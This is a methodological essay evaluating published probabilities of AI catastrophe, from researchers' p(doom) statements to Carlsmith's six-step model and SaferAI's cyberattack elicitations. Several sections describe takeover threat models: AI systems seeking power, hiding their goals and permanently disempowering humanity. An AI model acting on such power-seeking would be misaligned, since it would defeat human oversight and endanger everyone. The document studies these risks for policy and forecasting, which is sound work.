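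The tournament has the more balanced range of views, since its superforecasters were mostly skeptical and its experts leaned the other way. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament loses a point because its organizers didn't show how the experts who signed up differed from those who stayed away or dropped out, though they did warn that these experts might not be typical. The standing panel is the first AI exercise to meet a condition in full, because it has published selection criteria, a wide mix of disciplines and opinions, and a comparison of the people who answered with the people the organizers wanted. But the comparison can't make up for a 7% participation rate, which is less than half of AI Impacts' 15%.

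A journal had the tournament's results independently reviewed before publishing them in 2025, two years after the institute released them. Outsiders can also read The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), a public assessment of a report that is largely about how the organizers obtained the forecasts. The organizers don't seem to have replied point by point. The Unjournal later asked Claude to compare the two versions of the paper and judge whether the comments had changed it. Claude answered that some changes might reflect the comments, but that the authors hadn't taken up several major suggestions.

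The standing panel's first report is a working paper, and the institute published the wave 9 results in its newsletter a few weeks or months after the survey closed. Several outside academics co-wrote the first report, so they don't count as independent reviewers. The forum readers who found the mistake about votes acted as reviewers, but only after the 23% had been published as a probability.

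## Do individual researchers' stated estimates meet the conditions?

Some of the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from a single sentence in an interview or a social media post. One advantage over anonymous surveys is that readers can see who gave each estimate. Kotra and colleagues wanted experts who would publicly put their names to their judgments, and the six people in this table have done so.

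| Person | Probability | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 95% (undated) | Human extinction | No date |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% (2025) | Things going "really, really badly" | No date |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist and Turing Award winner | About 20% (2023) | A catastrophic outcome | No date |
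| Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team | More than 10% (2026) | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% (2026) | Human extinction | Unclear |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Less than 0.01% (2024) | AI wiping out humanity | No date |

### Events, assumptions and reasons

Hubinger's statement is the clearest of the six. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

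Yudkowsky's 95% seems to be the chance of extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence, though it could also be the chance overall. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. If he thought there was a 30% chance that governments would prevent anyone from building one (an invented figure), a 95% risk if somebody builds it would be about 67% overall.

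Amodei's phrase could cover anything from extinction to a permanent dictatorship. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives his estimate as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but doesn't define the event any more precisely.

Bengio explained enough of his reasoning for an analyst to know what to ask him about. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and thought it more than 50% likely that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, but his estimate was 20%. He also mentioned other inputs, and may have allowed for attacks that fail. His estimate is now more than three years old. In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin,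 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). A regulator could consider that proposal without settling on a percentage.

LeCun's estimates have become less precise. In 2024 he put the risk below 0.01% and said it was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. More recently, Scribner reports, he said any estimate would be a wild guess but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To turn that into a number, a regulator would have to know how likely LeCun thinks nuclear war is. If his answer were 10%, "a lot less" might mean 1%, a hundred times the upper limit he gave in 2024.

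Hinton's reasons are mostly about how a disaster could happen. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Hinton's view that an AI system given an ordinary goal may work out intermediate goals of its own, some of which could lead it to get rid of people. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it would support an estimate of 1% or 50% just as well as one of 10%.

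Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar complaint in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science" and isn't scientific just because it came from a scientist. Huang has an obvious financial interest in people not fearing AI. But Hinton had conceded much of the point a month earlier, when he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

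### Hinton's answers since 2023

Hinton has answered many times when asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces an early exchange with CBS in which he laughed at being asked for the chance, said it was somewhere between zero and 100%, and then added that it was "not inconceivable". He has since given actual numbers.

| Date | Event | Period | Probability |
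|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wiping out humanity | None | "Not inconceivable" |
| December 2024 | Human extinction | About thirty years | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | AI systems taking control | None | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Twenty years | 20% |
| September 2026 | Human extinction | Possibly ten years | 10% |

Hinton's April 2025 estimate of the chance that AI takes control, reported by Fortune, was 10 to 20%, the same figure he gave for human extinction in December 2024. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, so a takeover should be more likely than extinction unless most of the extinction risk comes from people misusing AI. The interviews don't show whether Hinton believes a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone or uses "10 to 20%" as a general measure of how worried he is.

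Reporters have made the comparison harder by describing the same estimate as the chance of different outcomes. Hinton repeated his 10–20% estimate on CNN in August 2026. On September 9, Scribner reported it as Hinton's probability of doom, and noted that people use "doom" to mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Two weeks later, Scribner described it as the chance of "societal collapse". In October, Constantin wrote that it was the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades.

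The missing dates also matter. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about the Anthropic researcher's warning of a risk above 10% within ten years. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his reply that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years but now thought it might be ten years away or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

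Hinton's estimate of the annual risk may have risen since 2024, even though the percentage he gives has stayed the same or fallen. His earlier estimate of 10–20% over thirty years, spread evenly, is about 0.35–0.75% a year. If his new 10% covers ten years, it comes to about 1% a year.

It is also unclear how much of the number is Hinton's own. In June 2024 he said his independent impression was above 50%, but he came down to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but it complicates combining his estimate with other people's. If Hinton has already lowered his estimate because LeCun disagrees, averaging it with LeCun's counts LeCun's opinion twice. Analysts using the Sheffield method could ask Hinton for his independent estimate before any discussion.

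Hinton doesn't claim much precision. In dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of his July 2025 talk, he describes the numbers as gut feelings. In the April 2025 interview, he said the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%. That range may be more useful to a regulator than the numbers, since it shows how little he thinks anyone knows, which is what Lohn wanted experts to make clear. Hinton added that pretty much all the experts could agree on those limits, but Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and LeCun's 2024 figure was far below 1%.

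Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would also refuse to board at 0.38%, so his argument works well as a warning without an exact number. But a regulator that imposed restrictions on everyone because of a 10% risk would have to explain where that figure came from.

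### How Hubinger's number changed in three days

Hubinger posted his estimate on September 8, 2026, in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. The next day, Maxwell (2026) reported it as 10% instead of more than 10% in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and added that this was the risk "without proper safeguards". That condition changes the meaning, because the overall risk could be well below 10% if good safeguards are likely. By September 11, 凤凰网 was attributing the estimate to Coxon.

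A minister's adviser could have read all three versions in the same week. If the number had come from a published questionnaire, the adviser could have looked up the exact question and answer. But the only record is the original post, which many people who repeat the number will never read.

### Verdicts

The first column scores a single statement at its best, such as Hubinger's. The second scores a list of well-known people's numbers.

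| Condition | Single statement | List |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Not met (1 of 4) | Not met (0 of 4) |
| Transparency | Partly met (2 of 4) | Partly met (2 of 4) |
| Peer review | Not met (0 of 4) | Not met (0 of 4) |
| Representativeness | Not met (0 of 3) | Not met (1 of 4) |

Hubinger's estimate partly meets the conditions for elicitation because it names an event and a period. But nobody wrote a protocol for him, gave him balanced evidence, trained him to avoid bias or checked his answer against his other beliefs. A list of researchers' estimates does not meet even the requirement to name an event and a period, because its entries are about different events.

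On transparency, the public knows who gave each answer and where that person works. This meets the item on conflicts of interest only if the item is read generously, since an employer's name doesn't show whether someone owns shares. The estimates fail the other two items because the speakers rarely state their assumptions or explain how they got from their reasons to a number, though Bengio comes closest to doing so.

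The speakers' interests could raise or lower their estimates. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a publicity disaster or deliberate fear marketing. A high estimate might attract investors by making the product sound powerful, or put them off by suggesting future lawsuits. Coxon, by contrast, accuses executives and senior researchers of choosing moderate words in public while admitting in private that they are afraid. If that's true, requiring names makes the answers less honest, and coded answers would be better.

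A single researcher can't be representative, and the item about people who declined to answer doesn't apply. A list of individual estimates can be slightly more representative because it may include the whole range of opinion, from LeCun to Yampolskiy.

### Why a list isn't a panel

A typical online list of p(doom) figures has a few dozen entries. It mixes AI researchers with investors, technology journalists and a live streamer, and nobody explains how they were chosen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest one source of bias in who gets listed, which is that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. People who think the question is meaningless have less reason to offer a number.

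Lists of these estimates also mix up dates. One list dates the 5–50% estimate of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to 2025, but Legg gave it in 2011. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, usually appears with 50%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. Semafor reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, but he gave no new number, so lists still show the one from 2023.

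The average of such a list would depend mainly on who is on it. The mean of the six numbers in the first table is about 27%, if Yudkowsky counts as 95% and LeCun as 0.01%. Replacing Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who has said 0%, lowers the mean to about 11% and the median from 15% to 10%. The Yucca Mountain result, by contrast, changed little when the analysts simulated other panels.

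The same six people could still be very useful in an elicitation. At Yucca Mountain, Bruce Crowe had to defend his published views to nine colleagues. Hinton and LeCun could defend theirs to an analyst who asks each what evidence would change his mind. Their main disagreement might turn out to be about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, or about whether people will notice in time.

Analysts could also ask each person about what they know best. Hubinger could estimate how likely today's training methods are to produce a system that hides its goals, and Amodei how likely a company is to delay a release when a safety test goes badly. None of the six specializes in epidemics or international politics, so other experts would have to judge whether an engineered virus could kill everyone or whether governments would agree on a ban. Carlsmith tried to split up the question in this way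 on his own.

### Lina Khan's 15%

Officials also give such numbers. Lina Khan, while chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, put her p(doom) at 15% and called this techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts. They would want a number about a thousand times smaller before calling anyone a techno-optimist.

Khan's description makes more sense in context, since 15% does sound hopeful compared with Yudkowsky's 95%, or even Amodei's 25%. But if "doom" means extinction, a 15% chance is an expected loss of more than a billion lives. Narayanan and Kapoor think officials typically use the estimates this way. In their view, experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers then reduce those numbers to vague feelings. The two researchers would rather drop the numbers and use plain words, but words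 can be vague too, as Morgan found with "likely".

A regulator with a written threshold would have had a better comparison for Khan's 15%. At Yucca Mountain, for example, the Department of Energy could ignore an event if its chance of happening over 10,000 years was below 0.01%. Khan's figure is 1,500 times that threshold, and even the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would accept as optimistic, about 0.015%, is above it.

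## Do models that break the risk into steps meet the conditions?

A decomposed model replaces one hard question with several easier ones, each about how likely a step is if the earlier steps have happened. Readers who reject the answer can then say which step they reject. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. Newer models cover narrower dangers, such as criminals using AI for ransomware attacks, and some use estimates from a panel of experts instead of one author.

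### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their plans accurately account for what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any goal, a system whose goals are slightly wrong might try to gain power and stop people from taking it back.

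| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
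| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these numbers. For example, he puts the step from damage to disempowerment at 40%. Damage of $1 trillion, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and a disaster of that size might frighten governments into banning some systems. But a world that had let AI do that much damage would already be in serious trouble. The 65% for the first step is his own forecast of AI progress. He doesn't argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. A reader who is now certain that such systems will exist by 2070 gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%.

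In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new numbers for the steps. Making the first two steps certain would raise the product of all six to only 9.9%, so he must have raised his probability for a later step or added some probability for scenarios the six steps don't cover.

Small changes to the steps add up quickly. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives

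0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. Raising every step by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127

or 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build is 40% or 50%. The steps with low probabilities matter most here, since cutting 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the total, while cutting 95% to 85% removes only about a tenth.

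Carlsmith got a wider range, from about 1% to about 40%, when he tried his own low and high values for each step. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report, and their estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest was nearly four million times the lowest, whereas the Yucca Mountain volcanologists' means differed by a factor of only 20. Agreeing on the steps therefore does little to make people agree on the total if they have no common evidence for the numbers.

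### Does splitting the question lower the answer?

Yudkowsky and others argue that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the product. If Carlsmith had added four more steps and given each a probability of 90%, his 5.1% estimate would have fallen to 3.4%, even if the new steps only restated the old ones.

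People also find it hard to estimate each step as if the earlier steps had already happened. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives an example from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked at the start. If Silver had therefore raised the chance for each of the last three stages to 90%, his estimate would have been 9%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low.

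Carlsmith discusses both problems and replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

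Some of his reviewers objected more fundamentally that the calculation should start from what humanity needs in order to be safe, since that might also require many things to go right. Suppose, for illustration, that safety depends on six things, each 90% likely if the others before it have gone well. The chance that all six go well is only 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith did rewrite his argument in terms of escaping catastrophe, but he kept the same steps, so this tested the effect of the wording and not of the structure. The two sides disagree about whether catastrophe or safety requires many things to happen, and multiplying probabilities can't resolve that disagreement.

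The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. He doesn't count disasters after 2070 or those in which people use AI to seize power or kill. AI Impacts' survey covered all of these in its general question about extinction or disempowerment, so although both produced 5%, neither estimate confirms the other.

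Two of his other doubts point towards a lower number. The argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He also says most people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both, but readers can't tell from the report how much difference that made.

### How one set of answers became 1.6%

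The averaging method can change the result even more than the number of steps does. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, the health economist Bates applied a version of Carlsmith's chain to answers from 42 people in online communities interested in AI. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents had to assume that someone will invent artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and the questions had no deadline, so the results should be higher than Carlsmith's.

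Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. But Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, which came from a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarized the results with the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the values and taking a root, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary mean does.

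To see which part of this procedure lowers the answer, suppose just two people each estimate the probability of two steps. The optimist gives each step 10%, and the pessimist gives each step 90%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 25% |
| Mix the two people's answers in every possible way, then take the ordinary mean of the products | 25% |
| Mix the answers in the same way, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 12.5% |
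| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | 41% |

Mixing the answers doesn't lower the ordinary mean at all. The fall comes from the geometric mean. Critics on the forum where Bates posted the essay calculated that the ordinary mean of the simulated results was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. (With independent random picks it should have been close to 18.7%, so something else in the calculation must explain the rest of the difference.)

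The critics argued that anyone acting on a probability needs the ordinary mean. If a regulator thinks a chemical plant is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of exploding, the right probability is 25%, because about 25 of 100 such plants would explode. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and a regulator who used it would spend far too little on prevention. Bates replied that there are sound reasons to use the geometric mean when combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and that the whole spread of results matters more than any average.

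The critics have the better argument about the 1.6%, at least as a number for policy. The spread of results is also hard to interpret. Each result combines answers from several people, so a run that joins an optimist's view of one step to a pessimist's view of the next may represent nobody's opinion. Bates describes the results as possible worlds and concludes that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. David Keith's warning applies here too, since the share of answers below 3% isn't the probability that the risk is below 3%.

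The step-by-step answers are more useful than the average. The self-described experts and the other respondents gave similar numbers for most steps, but they disagreed about whether people could contain an AI system that had started to misbehave. The experts gave a 76% chance that it would disempower humanity, while the average for all respondents was 57%. Bates recommends more research on that question. Bates also admits that respondents understood some terms, including "alignment", in different ways, so even this finding needs a better survey.

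### Estimating one kind of attack

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, builds models of much narrower events and asks specialists for the numbers. Its researchers also try to link each number to AI test results, so that the estimate changes as AI improves.

They first tried this on a single step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists how likely the group was to create working malware with an AI model's help. The researchers described the model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. For each of five exercises, the specialists assumed it was the hardest the model could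 reliably solve. The easiest of the five took the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest took five and a half hours.

The researchers followed the IDEA protocol, whose steps are to investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The specialists had seven and a half minutes to study an exercise and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it. The workshop lasted two hours. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who misunderstood what they were estimating.

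Professional forecasters in another study put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues told the specialists this figure at the start. The specialists raised it to 30–35% for the AI models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench, though Murray and colleagues report large disagreements between individuals. Giving the specialists the 25% figure provided a common baseline, but it may also have kept their estimates for existing models close to 25%.

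Malware is only one part of the scenario, so none of these percentages is the probability of a successful attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate the rest. For each type of attack, analysts multiply four quantities: how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million (all invented figures). The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, the attempts each makes and the success rate, the expected damage rises eightfold, to $80 million.

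These models can also include alternative routes, which Carlsmith's single chain can't. If attackers have a 30% chance of getting in through a phishing email and an independent 40% chance of getting in through a software flaw, their chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Analysts leave out routes they haven't thought of, so standard practice is to add a small allowance for them. Murray and colleagues set that allowance to zero for simplicity, which makes their result too low if they missed an important route.

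The elicitation is much more thorough than in the pilot. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They receive past attack rates, case studies, advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. When the analysts combine the answers, each run of the simulation uses all of one expert's answers before moving on to another's, which keeps an optimist's answers together and avoids the mixing in Bates's method.

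Murray and colleagues also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They sent one cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, after secretly replacing three of them and the reasons for them. The specialist objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and numbers for which some past data exist.

The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to spying by powerful states, and estimates the expected economic damage per year from each. In seven of the nine, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of the time than without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the elicitation, but only for one kind of attack. They disagreed more about quantities with no upper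 limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when they had to imagine more capable AI.

For the other attacks, the analysts used a language model told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. Its probabilities were close to the human experts' in the one case they could compare, but its estimates of effects on quantities were often smaller, and its answers showed less uncertainty. A regulator following Kotra and colleagues would have trouble with these answers, because software can't disclose a conflict of interest or stand publicly behind a judgment. The analysts recommend against using the report's exact numbers for decisions yet.

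Even good estimates would cover only the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate total risk but found that experts needed a lot of detail to give credible estimates, which left less time for other scenarios. The attacks that matter most for AI catastrophe are rare and extremely costly. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates such attacks and recommend modeling them separately.

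### Methods from nuclear power

SaferAI's approach draws on probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear plant or spacecraft will fail. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use of its main techniques was a study of reactor safety that the NRC published in 1975. Analysts might start with a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the cooling system fails one time in 100 and the backup fails one time in ten, the plant would suffer all three failures once in a million years. But if the two cooling systems share a power supply and always fail together, the answer is once in 100,000 years. (These numbers are invented.)

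AI is harder to analyse this way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a power network consists of parts with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into such parts. An AI system may also find a way to cause harm that its designers did not include in the diagram. Under the paper's framework, assessors trace how the system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm. They record their assumptions and place the likelihood in a broad band, whose upper limit is often ten times its lower limit, instead of choosing an exact percentage.

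Broad bands suit the evidence better. If one band ran from 1% to 10% and the next from 10% to 100%, moving Carlsmith's steps up or down by ten points would shift the answer by at most one band. But someone still has to choose the band, and a regulator comparing a rule's costs and benefits may need something narrower. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook for making such assessments but no finished estimate, so there is no panel or result to score.

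Another approach is to draw a network showing which factors affect which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes this for cyberattacks, with a range of values for each factor. A network can show that skilled attackers are more likely to succeed at several steps, which simply multiplying the steps' probabilities misses. But experts have to supply many more probabilities. If an outcome depends on ten factors that can each be present or absent, a complete table for that outcome needs 1,024.

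Most existing models avoid that work by assuming that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say "is rarely justified". Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. SaferAI's models, for example, don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would surely attract more criminals. Jackson and colleagues, who organized a workshop of 22 specialists, report that the field hasn't agreed on the best methods. This is awkward for AI developers in Europe, because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it.

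Some researchers replace expert judgments with measurements. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI models on several conditions that could lead to loss of control and multiplies the scores. In simulations, models with higher scores failed more often (correlation 0.57). The combined score shows how close a model is to dangerous conditions and could help a regulator compare two models. To turn it into the probability of a catastrophe, someone would still have to judge how often such conditions arise outside the laboratory and how much harm would follow.

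### Verdicts

The table compares Carlsmith's original 5% with SaferAI's elicited estimates. The second column counts a step if SaferAI took it in either the pilot or the nine-expert study. It doesn't cover the estimates from simulated experts.

| Condition | One author (Carlsmith) | Elicited (SaferAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Not met (1 of 4) | Met (4 of 4) |
| Transparency | Met (4 of 4) | Partly met (3 of 4) |
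| Peer review | Met (4 of 4) | Not met (1 of 4) |
| Representativeness | Not met (0 of 3) | Partly met (2 of 4) |

Setting out the steps doesn't count as elicitation. Carlsmith argued both sides of most of them, but nobody questioned him from a tested script or trained him to judge probabilities. He says the steps aren't precise enough for a proper forecast, and the clairvoyant would need to ask what "much harder" means. He did check his answer against other versions of the argument and revise it, which counts in his favor. SaferAI defined its attacks in detail and, in both studies, let the experts revise their estimates after a discussion. The pilot showed that experts could misread the question. The later method added calibration exercises and more background evidence, and it is the first AI exercise reviewed here to meet this condition in full, though only for one kind of cyberattack.

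Carlsmith does best on transparency. Readers can see each number, read the reasons for it and repeat the multiplication, and he discloses that he worked for a funder concerned about AI risk. His revised figure of more than 10% would score lower, because readers can't see which steps changed. SaferAI published the pilot's individual answers under codes and summarized the experts' reasons in the later study. It fails one transparency item because the cyber report sets out only one of its nine starting models in full, so readers can't use the report to repeat all the calculations.

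The peer review of Carlsmith's report is unusually open. A dozen reviews are public, some with his replies, and most came before the 2022 version that people now cite. Two of the reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares, had also commented on earlier drafts, but others had no evident part in the work. Several reviewers criticized how he divided the question, which is what the EPA task force wants reviewers to examine. Murray and colleagues thank 20 named advisers and reviewers for help with SaferAI's method. They don't say who advised and who reviewed, five of the 20 are also co-authors of the cyber report, and the comments aren't public.

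For the pilot, SaferAI invited people from universities, think tanks, research labs and government, looking for those who knew both cybersecurity and AI. That covers the main disciplines for a question about malware. But Murray and colleagues don't report trying to include people with opposing views, or comparing those who took part with the nine who declined or didn't reply. Carlsmith is a single author, so he can't represent a field. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities for his six steps and published each person's numbers and review. A regulator could use those answers to see how much the total depends on who estimates the steps, but Carlsmith's 5% doesn't take them into account.

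## Can anyone check whether these probabilities are accurate?

An estimate can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. The verifying phase at the end of EPA's interviews tests only whether an expert's answers are consistent with each other. Someone who gives humanity a 3% chance of extinction and a 97% chance of survival passes, and so does someone who says 0.001% and 99.999%, so the test can't show which of them is closer to the truth.

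When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. *The knowability of the future* uses about a million from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Across twelve subject areas, events happened about as often as the market prices implied. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the researchers also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A regulator would therefore want a forecasting record on the specific subject, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes.

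### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts test experts on seed questions, to which the analysts already know the answers, and give more weight to the experts who do well. The seed questions should resemble the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices before asking about future ones.

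Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the scoring. For each seed question, an expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low figure and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the high figure 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers. This formula measures how far an expert's results are from that pattern:

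2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares, and sᵢ are the actual shares. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, so scores closer to 1 are better.

A well-calibrated expert may still give ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Here are two invented experts who answer the same 20 questions:

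| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the low figure | 2 | 4 |
| Between the low figure and the median | 8 | 6 |
| Between the median and the high figure | 9 | 6 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × information | 0.83 | 0.012 |
| Share of the weight | 98.6% | 1.4% |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow. Eight of the 20 answers fell outside them, when only two should have. The formula gives

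2 × 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 12.4

and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only 0.6% of the time. B's narrow ranges earn twice A's information score, but that can't make up for a calibration score about 140 times lower. Cooke designed it this way so that experts can't gain influence just by sounding sure. Analysts can also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight at all.

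Suppose A puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and B puts it at 20%. The simple average is 10.5%. Cooke's weights give 0.986 × 1% + 0.014 × 20%, or about 1.3%, which is about an eighth of the simple average. The weights come from twenty questions about something else, so using them is reasonable only if skill on those questions carries over to estimating this probability.

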